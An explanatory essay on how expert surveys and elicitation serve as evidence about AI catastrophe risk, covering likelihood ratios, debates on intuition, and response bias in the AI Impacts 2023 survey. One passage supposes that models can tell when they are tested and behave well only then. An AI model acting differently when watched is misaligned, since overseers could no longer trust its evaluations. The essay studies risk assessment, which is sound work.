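# Expert judgement surveys as evidence about AI risk, and the limits of intuition

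## What expert judgement surveys are and where AI risk assessment uses them

In an expert judgement survey, researchers question specialists and use their answers as evidence about something that nobody can yet measure directly. Nuclear engineers, environmental health agencies and terrorism researchers use these surveys when data are scarce, and so do people who assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harms that worry AI risk assessors most, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened, but people must still decide how much to spend on preventing them and which models to release.

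Expert elicitation is the general name for asking specialists for judgements, often probabilities, by a planned procedure. The engineer Granger Morgan, in a 2014 talk titled *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defined it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", and warned against using it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Procedures range from online questionnaires that respondents fill in alone to sessions in which a facilitator trains a small group to state probabilities, shows them the evidence and has them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons.

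Three uses recur in AI risk assessment:

- Broad surveys put general questions to large numbers of researchers: in 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned more than 2,700 authors of papers at leading AI venues, and the median answer to one question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 per cent.
- Forecasting panels and Delphi panels (anonymous rounds of estimates with feedback in between) question fewer people about narrower matters, as when the non-profit SaferAI had experts estimate how much a model with a given score on hacking tests would help an attacker at each step of a cyberattack.
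- Staff surveys put questions about one particular model to employees of the company that built it: Anthropic, for example, has asked some of its own technical staff whether a new Claude model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher.

### Why assessors ask people

An insurer can estimate the flood risk in a valley by counting past floods, and can later check the estimate against new records. Major accidents are too rare for that. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, calls such judgement "most necessary, but also most questionable" in these cases.

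Nuclear engineers partly overcame the lack of a long record of reactor disasters. For the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they broke a disaster down into smaller events that engineers could observe, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities using a diagram of how one event leads to another. The method works if somebody can list in advance the ways the system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, because people use them for almost anything, their inner workings are opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

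There is no AI catastrophe on record, so analysts cannot yet check models of catastrophic risk against outcomes. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls this lack of evidence fortunate and observes that experts fall back on their best guesses. Data on smaller incidents is limited too. According to Jackson and colleagues, the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. To measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks, analysts also need data on attacks without it, which will become harder to find as attackers adopt AI for routine work.

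Developers have one plentiful source of data, the tests they run on their models. Many of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. A score on a hacking benchmark measures what the model can do under test conditions, but harm depends on much else. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, include capability scores among the inputs to a risk model. The risk model's output has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

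*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, points out that a malicious actor usually has to complete a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. A person who gets good advice on growing a pathogen still needs equipment, materials and a means of spreading it. Controls on the materials may affect the final risk more than anything the model can do. An assessor who has only the model's test score therefore has no information about most of the chain.

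Tests can also miss problems that show up only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, which may rely on outdated information. Jackson and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the purpose of tests. Evaluators simplify and control the setting so that others can reproduce the results and compare them across models, but a risk modeller needs to know what happens when defenders adapt.

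When nobody has tested a step, an expert looks at the score, considers the attackers and defences, and gives a probability for that step. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing use of elicitation as partly a way of compensating for weak evaluations, and they worry that heavy reliance on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They also note that experts struggle to give informed answers without data to anchor them. Weak evaluations therefore increase the need for expert judgement while leaving experts with less evidence to base it on. Morgan's companion article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, acknowledges that on some topics there may be no experts who know enough to make predictions.

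The usual defence of expert surveys is that policy decisions have to be made before the evidence is conclusive. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010), a guide from another field with thin data, presents formal elicitation as one of the only options for drawing together scientific knowledge in that situation. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it has no bearing on whether their answers are right.

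### Intuition, probability and calibration

Rae and Alexander compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. A slightly longer version of their example will introduce the terms.

Suppose a jar holds 250 marbles. A visitor looks at it and thinks "about 240". This is an intuition, a judgement that seems right to a person without explicit derivation or measurement. When asked how sure she is that the jar holds more than 200, she says 0.9. This is a subjective probability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a person expects something. The number of marbles is already fixed, so the 0.9 describes what the visitor knows. A shopkeeper who filled the jar could say 1 and be equally reasonable. Touzet and colleagues likewise describe the probabilities that experts supply for risk estimates as "degrees of belief", which an analyst can update as new information comes in.

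In forecasting, a question resolves when its true answer becomes known. "Will this company report a break-in to its servers before 31 December?" resolves at the end of the year, provided that whoever wrote it defined what counts as a break-in. For "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?", nobody would be left to score the forecasts if the answer were yes, and a no would come too late to be useful.

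Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One jar, or one forecast, is almost no evidence of it either way, so suppose the visitor goes through a hundred jars and for each gives a range that she is 90 per cent sure contains the true number. She is well calibrated if about ninety of the ranges contain it, and overconfident if only sixty do. Somebody who knows little can also be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so good calibration doesn't make the ranges informative. Rae and Alexander think a narrower range is better only if the calibration holds up.

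The visitor could also have calculated the number by counting 25 marbles in the top layer, taking the jar to be ten layers deep, and multiplying. Another person could then check each step and identify any that is wrong. But if the label hides half the jar, she has to guess the number of layers, so the calculation still relies partly on intuition.

Most survey answers combine evidence with intuition. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent may have read about trends in computing power, followed the arguments about whether developers can control their systems, and watched models fail in the laboratory. No formula converts all that into a probability, so the researcher settles on a figure that feels about right. If the questionnaire asks only for the figure, readers cannot tell how much of it rests on evidence.

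Jackson and colleagues describe a more elaborate method from SaferAI, in which analysts split an attack into steps and ask experts for a probability at each. The analysts then run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of likely yearly damage. Others can inspect the arithmetic, but many of the inputs are still people's estimates of what a benchmark score means for a real attack, and each estimate may be part derivation and part hunch.

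Rae and Alexander allow that experts who answer by intuition may draw on knowledge they cannot fully put into words and still predict better than outsiders. They contrast these experts with civil engineers, who know how to calculate whether a structure will stand. A critic can check an engineer's calculations, but can test an unexplained hunch only against the expert's record on earlier questions whose answers are now known.

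### "This risk is real" and "this model is safe"

People use expert answers to argue either that a risk is serious enough to deserve research, money or rules, or that a particular model is safe enough for a company to release. They mostly use broad surveys for the first claim and staff surveys for the second, and they use panels for both.

One credible route to serious harm is enough to show that a risk is real, but a claim of safety must cover every route, including those nobody has thought of. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current risk models may be lower bounds, because modellers can work through only a few of the possible scenarios. A worrying lower bound therefore supports the claim that the risk is real, but a low one gives little support to the claim that the AI model is safe, since the danger may lie in a scenario the modellers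 left out.

The consequences of errors also differ. If experts wrongly persuade a government that a risk is real, the government wastes money on research and perhaps holds back useful products. If they wrongly dismiss the risk, nobody prepares for it, though later evidence may still change minds. But if experts wrongly judge a model safe, the mistake takes effect as soon as the model is released, and a company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

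How accurate an expert's estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from holding back a harmless one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × H and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D, so release is the better choice only when p is below D / (D + H). Suppose H is 999 times D, which makes the threshold 1 in 1,000. An expert who says 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 100 then changes the decision from holding the model back to releasing it. For an official deciding whether the danger deserves a research programme, estimates of 1 per cent and 5 per cent may well lead to the same decision, so a rough estimate is enough.

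Jackson and colleagues reach a similar view from the modelling side. They write that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rough or directional estimates may be enough for choosing which safeguards to work on first. The same expert answers can therefore be good enough for prioritising safeguards but inadequate for setting a threshold. These uses are not always easy to separate, because a government might cite the reality of a risk to justify something as drastic as a ban, and that claim would then need stronger evidence too.

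The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, states that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

### What risk-management guidance asks of experts

Official guidance gives expert judgement a supporting role. NIST's voluntary framework calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Assessors should consult outside specialists, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation largely decides how much to consult. Domain experts also help check whether the system performs as intended. NIST sets a higher standard for release, when the organisation should have demonstrated that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

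The January 2025 draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, was more specific. It suggested that developers involve experts in predicting what a planned model will be able to do, and use "real data, case studies, or expert opinions" when describing who might misuse it and how. It also recommended consulting experts on test design so that the tasks resemble real situations, which uses expert judgement to improve a measurement rather than replace it.

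In Europe the main text is the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which concerns only the most advanced models, signatories must test their models with methods that are at least state of the art. Expert interviews and panels are optional and appear alongside web searches and literature reviews in a list of ways to gather background information. The chapter separately mentions surveys and pooled forecasts as material a company may use to estimate how soon its models will reach the next tier of risk.

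At a later step, signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". For harms with no history, these estimates have to come from someone's judgement. The chapter's drafters seem to have expected mistakes here. A company that declares a risk acceptable must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in the assessment, and the chapter gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. Hardly any such history exists for judgements about AI catastrophes.

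## When a reported judgement counts as evidence

An expert's report supports a claim only if the expert is more likely to give that report when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this support. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

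Suppose that 5 per cent of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and a company asks an expert about one of them. This expert says "safe" about 90 per cent of the safe models and about 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous, so the expert says "safe" about 855 safe models and 30 dangerous ones. If the company hears "safe", its model is one of those 885, and the chance that it is dangerous is 30 in 885, or about 3.4 per cent. As a formula:

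P(dangerous | "safe") = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.034

The verdict lowers the estimate only from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent, although it sounds reassuring. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. The table keeps the 90 per cent rate for safe models and varies the rate for dangerous ones.

| How often the expert says "safe" about a dangerous model | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance of danger after hearing "safe" |
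|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3 | 1.7% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.4% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

As the two rates approach each other, the verdict loses its value, however confident the expert sounds.

Someone's verdicts can be mostly correct and still be worthless as evidence. A person who calls every model "safe" is correct for 95 per cent of the 1,000 models, while the expert in the example is correct for only 87.5 per cent. But the constant verdict of "safe" is no evidence of safety, because dangerous models receive it as often as safe ones. An expert's warnings can also be stronger evidence than the same expert's reassurances. The expert in the example says "dangerous" for 20 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so that verdict raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent.

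Some release decisions need far higher ratios than these. With the threshold of 1 in 1,000 from the earlier release example, a "safe" verdict needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 to lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to the threshold. An expert who correctly calls 90 per cent of safe models "safe" could then wrongly call no more than about one in 58 dangerous models "safe".

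The hard part is estimating the two rates. A hospital can estimate them for a radiologist by comparing old scan readings with what surgeons later found. Nobody can do the same for experts judging whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, because no model has caused one.

### Philosophers on whether intuitions are evidence

When nobody can measure these rates, people may defend a judgement by arguing that it comes from a good source. Philosophers have long had this kind of dispute about intuitions.

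Bealer (1996) holds that intuitions are evidence, alongside experiences, observations and testimony. In one of Bealer's examples, a driver has passed miles of what look like herds of sheep and justifiably believes that there is a sheep in the pasture. In the usual continuation of such stories, the animal in view only looks like a sheep, but a real sheep happens to be standing out of sight. The belief is then justified and true, but most philosophers have the intuition that the driver does not *know* it. Defenders of intuition take this intuition as good evidence against the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

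In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer describes an intuition as a way things seem to the intellect, which is different from a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason to separate the two is that a person can have an intuition without believing it. Bealer also requires a basic source of evidence to be reliably tied to the truth, according to *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, a 2007 handout for a Harvard philosophy course. Bealer thinks intuitions meet this requirement, given the right account of what it is to possess a concept. Ernest Sosa similarly holds that an intuition justifies a belief only if it comes from a competence to tell whether a claim is true just by understanding it.

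Elijah Chudnoff's condition is easier to meet. Ichikawa (2015) explains in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy* that, for Chudnoff, the experience of something intuitively seeming true gives a person some justification for believing it. Chudnoff's example is the claim that every concave figure can be rounded out to a convex one with a larger area and a shorter perimeter. Most people have no opinion about this until they think about it, and then it seems true.

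According to *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* (Pust, 2017), critics of these views object that intuitions are unverifiable, unreliable or scientifically unacceptable. Bealer replies that strict empiricism, which accepts only experience as evidence, is incoherent because empiricists use intuitions to decide what counts as an observation or a justified theory. If intuitions are reliable enough for that, empiricists need a reason to reject them elsewhere.

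Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch think both sides misdescribe philosophy. In their view, philosophers argue for their judgements about imaginary cases instead of relying on intuitions. Cappelen's *X-Phi without Intuitions?* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Stewart Cohen. Mary and John are at Los Angeles airport and need to know whether a flight stops in Chicago, where they have an important meeting. A passenger called Smith looks at an itinerary and says he knows it does. Mary and John worry about misprints and late changes, agree that Smith doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline.

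Cohen argues for an answer rather than relying on a feeling. If the itinerary is good enough for Smith to know that the plane stops in Chicago, Cohen reasons, it is good enough for Mary and John to know it too. They should then be able to say that they know the plane stops there but still need to check, which sounds very odd. Cohen then considers other answers and reaches only a tentative conclusion.

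Cappelen concludes that surveys of people's reactions to such cases have no bearing on the philosophy. Cappelen has argued in a book that a remark such as "this is delicious" is simply true or false, not true relative to somebody's taste. If 8.2 per cent more students in Hong Kong than in New Jersey agreed, that would not change Cappelen's mind, because the survey would not address any of the reasons.

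Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, defends this view and applies it to Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier describes a character who has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. On Horvath's reading, Gettier supports this judgement with a reason, that the belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", rather than by appealing to an intuition.

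One objection is that arguments need premises, and the premise that coincidence rules out knowledge may itself be an intuition. Horvath answers that nobody has traced the arguments carefully enough to show that they end in intuitions. Some philosophers, such as Laurence BonJour and Frances Kamm, openly rely on intuition, and Horvath accepts that nobody knows how common this is. Horvath also discusses a 2017 experiment by Wysocki, in which participants judged a case about a stopped clock. Giving them an argument for or against knowledge had no significant effect on their answers. If this were true in general, philosophers might be making up their arguments afterwards to explain judgements that come from somewhere else, but one case is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

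Ichikawa agrees with Cappelen that intuitions are generally not the evidence, but thinks research on them still matters. In Ichikawa's main example, Bullwinkle knows the rules of chess but plays badly. He is blindfolded beside a game that White can win in one move. When the blindfold slips, he sees the position on the board, which gives him conclusive evidence that White can win, although he doesn't notice the winning move and has no intuition about it. If he later improves and the move becomes obvious to him, he has become better at using the evidence but has no more of it than before.

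Suppose instead that Bullwinkle just has a feeling that White is winning. His weakness at chess is not evidence about the position, but it gives him a good reason to distrust the feeling. Ichikawa argues that experiments in which the order of questions changes people's answers (covered in a later section) can similarly give philosophers reason to doubt their own judgement. Ichikawa compares this to hiring. Biologists do not treat gender as evidence of scientific ability, but a 2012 study by Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues found that they were biased against women applying to manage a laboratory. They would be wrong to ignore that finding on the grounds that they never treated gender as evidence.

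### Reasons and numbers in a survey

Bealer's and Sosa's defences of intuition offer little support to forecasts about AI. They concern what a person can tell from understanding a concept, such as knowledge, and nobody can tell how many cyberattacks a new model will cause from understanding the concept of a cyberattack.

Chudnoff's principle doesn't have this restriction, but it is about the person who has the intuition. If a catastrophe seems quite likely to a researcher, that may give the researcher some reason to believe it is. But a minister who reads the survey hasn't had that experience, and knows only that the researcher answered 5 per cent. Ichikawa describes a view from Jessica Brown that fits the minister's position better. For Brown, the evidence is the psychological fact that somebody has the intuition, and it supports a conclusion because such intuitions are reliable signs of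 the truth, so the minister still needs the likelihood ratio.

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the reasons behind an answer matter more than the number. Two researchers might both say 5 per cent. One explains that models can sometimes tell when developers are testing them, so good behaviour in tests may not last after release. The other says that 5 per cent felt about right. The minister can investigate the first explanation and, if it proves wrong, discount that researcher's estimate. Horvath recommends that philosophers always argue for their judgements about cases, even when they have strong intuitions, because arguments are more transparent. This advice seems just as good for people who answer risk surveys.

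Wysocki's result is grounds for caution, since respondents may invent their reasons after choosing a number. If so, the reasons don't explain how they arrived at it, but other people can still check whether the reasons are good.

A minister who can't follow a technical argument has to rely on the person making it. Ichikawa's view suits this situation, because the minister needs to know whether that person is competent and whether irrelevant factors sway their answers. A later section covers the conditions under which people develop skill they can't fully explain.

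### Whether the subject has any experts

All of this assumes that someone can make an informed prediction. Morgan says this should be settled before any elicitation begins, because people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predictions about it. In Morgan's teaching example, a colleague who has driven to the airport many times estimates how long the trip will take. The colleague has a basis for the estimate, having found out each time how long the drive took.

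Morgan's doubts grow as questions move from empirical science and well-validated models towards outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave. Questions about AI risk fall at different points along this range. A security engineer may have a good idea whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw, having seen many flaws and many attempts to exploit them. But knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone an expert on whether humanity will lose control of AI this century, because that depends partly on technology that does not exist yet and partly on what companies, governments and attackers decide to do.

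If nobody has predictive expertise on a question, people would give the same answers whether or not the catastrophe was coming, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Asking more people would not help. The ratios of independent reports multiply, and 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1. (Experts who share sources and assumptions are not independent, which creates further problems that a later section takes up.)

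### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on anybody's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They discuss three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and find that none works for this question.

A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers, for example, look at accidents among similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by about 20 per cent depending on the comparison group, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. For extinction through AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are useless for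 the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

A forecaster can also use a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

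Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has only subjective judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with accurate records on earlier forecasting questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. The participants also wrote down their reasons, which readers can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor found that these were mostly speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and kill everybody by accident.

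Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough to justify trust in a forecaster. Nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land just because that forecaster was good at predicting elections. They also argue that a forecaster can make large errors about rare events and still have a good average score. In their example, forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For an event with a true chance of one in a million, G's estimate is ten thousand times too high, but G's average score is only slightly worse than F's because G is wrong only about the rarest events. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that F would come out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about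 a trillion under another.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and the number of questions needed would fall from a hundred million to roughly a hundred thousand. Only about a thousand of those would be about events with a chance below 1 per cent. A determined organiser could perhaps collect a thousand such questions about ordinary rare events. This would reveal a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but the objection about aliens would remain, because none of the questions would closely resemble extinction through AI.

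Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of these forecasts in public policy. They do not object to them as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they argue that governments owe citizens a justification for restricting their freedom, and that an unsupported forecast doesn't provide one. They are more favourable to forecasts of milestones in AI progress, where forecasters can build up a relevant track record.

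Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody can currently *show* that estimates of extinction risk track the truth. This does not establish that the estimates carry no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), because an untested instrument may still work. Their conclusion also needs the premise that people who want restrictions must justify their estimates, which they defend openly. Readers who think the same burden falls on people who want to keep building powerful AI will not accept the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented that uncertainty applies to both sides and asked how they could be confident of that prediction.

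### Evidence about opinion and evidence about the world

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, defended the surveys in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the wording changes, and that they differ so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group as a whole might still do better. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

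People have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Grace argues that if this were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, and that the survey proves it false. That some researchers are worried is a claim about opinion, and the evidence for it is excellent. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 replies from around 20,000 researchers, and all three versions of its extinction question had a median answer of 5 or 10 per cent, so well over a thousand people gave an answer of at least 5 per cent. Even if all the researchers who did not reply put the chance at zero, some researchers would still be worried, provided that 5 per cent counts as worry. To say what a *typical* AI researcher thinks, one would also need to know whether those who replied resemble the rest.

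Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using the estimates just to signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant. They write "so be it", but doubt that anybody needs such elaborate numbers for that purpose.

Whether survey answers are evidence about the world depends on what they are based on. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* distinguishes judgement, which uses information and knowledge, from opinion, which may simply fit a person's existing beliefs. A survey can measure both equally well without showing which it has measured. For instance, AI Impacts found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5 per cent, as everybody else. Grace uses this effectively to show that people already worried about AI did not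 produce the result by replying in greater numbers. But it does not show that the answers reflect special knowledge, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have much.

In the worked example, hearing "safe" lowers the estimated danger only because hearing "dangerous" would raise it. Likewise, anyone who would feel safer on learning that no AI researcher was worried must become at least slightly more concerned on learning that many are. A sceptic who denies that this worry is evidence must also deny that unanimous calm would have been evidence. That position is consistent and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but anyone who holds it cannot cite calm experts as a reason not to act.

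Grace's other reason resembles the usual argument that policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or let it proceed is implicitly betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. This is true only if the researchers' guesses are more accurate than the officials', which the survey does not test. Grace advises treating the answers as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

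## Who is asked, and who answers

Since 2022, organisers have asked several groups of specialists and forecasters how likely a global catastrophe is. The groups' median answers range from 0.08 per cent to 25 per cent, partly because the questions described different events over different periods, and partly because of whom the organisers invited and who replied.

A survey has non-response bias when the people who reply hold different views from the people who don't. People also select themselves much earlier, when they choose a career. A survey answered by every AI safety researcher in the world would have no non-response bias as a survey of that profession, but it would still be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

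### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts' October 2023 survey is the best documented of these. Its answers are now three years old, so they are better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think today.

For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Selecting experts by a rule like this prevents organisers from picking people whose views they like. It also brings in people who are skilled at building AI systems but have never studied the risks.

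The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about extinction would have no special reason to reply. The organisers offered 50 dollars, or an equal donation to charity, for a questionnaire that they estimated would take about 16 minutes. They first tested the payment by offering it to 5 per cent of the list and nothing to another 5 per cent. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders.

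About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, but suggested that organisers who write to more than 20,000 people should expect about 10 per cent. AI Impacts also points to a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4 per cent. Even with a respectable response rate, the results could be biased, because the 85 per cent who did not reply might have answered differently.

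Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The organisers also gave each person one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, give these results:

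| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For the chance of extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent, and a journalist could truthfully report either as the researchers' estimate. The middle half of the answers to that question spanned 19 percentage points, so neither average represents a shared estimate.

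Many respondents who gave substantial probabilities to disaster were optimists overall. On the long-run question, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it described them as "coming soon".

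### How much the missing 85 per cent could matter

Researchers who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts has responded to this concern, first by considering whether people quit the questionnaire when they reached the questions about extinction. Few did, since about 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who quit or skipped a question was among the least concerned, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5 per cent.

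Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so AI Impacts thinks their leaving can have had only a small effect on the results.

Some people may have guessed the subject before opening the survey, because the organisers have ties to the AI safety community and the invitation linked to their earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried different logos on the invitations and saw similar response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 survey, run when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, found the same median probability for extremely bad outcomes.

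Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia 84 per cent as likely. Not all of these differences affect the risk estimates, since academics and industry researchers had the same median for extinction, 5 per cent. Respondents who had graduated in Asia had a median of 10 per cent, so more replies from them would have either raised the overall median or left it unchanged.

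Comparisons of this kind cannot detect a difference of opinion between two people with similar jobs in the same country. AI Impacts therefore also looks at how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 10.3 per cent said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share of committed safety researchers. Among all respondents, 57.8 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone in the 10.3 per cent did so, removing them would still leave the share at about 53 per cent and the median at 5 per cent or above.

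Finally, as the previous section noted, the median answer was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. The questionnaire illustrated "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this." Such people seem unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI.

This is a convincing case that a group of worried activists did not produce the 5 per cent median. A milder bias across the whole sample is harder to rule out. The median for all 18,459 people would fall below 5 per cent if fewer than about 49 per cent of those who did not reply would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent of those who did reply. Differences of this size exist within the survey, where the share was 48 per cent among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

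An earlier survey also suggests the median could be somewhat lower. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put a very similar question to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. About 20 per cent replied, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. Nobody knows whether the median was lower because different people replied or because of something about the questionnaire.

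AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than 50 dollars to take part. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the email, and they gave the same answers as everybody else, there would be much less reason to worry about those who still hadn't replied. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why, but only twelve responded. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

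### Answers from people who had hardly thought about it

The unchanged median is reassuring about the sampling, but it does not show that the answers reflect special knowledge. People who had hardly thought about the subject could have arrived at 5 per cent in several ways.

Respondents who answer quickly may still be applying what they know from their work. A researcher who has watched many systems behave unexpectedly could reasonably infer, within a minute or so, that much more powerful systems might be hard to control.

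They may also have had no view of their own and repeated one from the news or from colleagues. The survey took place a few months after two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Or they may have chosen 5 per cent because it is a round number that seems to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". In either case they would probably have given the same answer if the true risk were far smaller, so the likelihood ratio of their answers would be close to 1.

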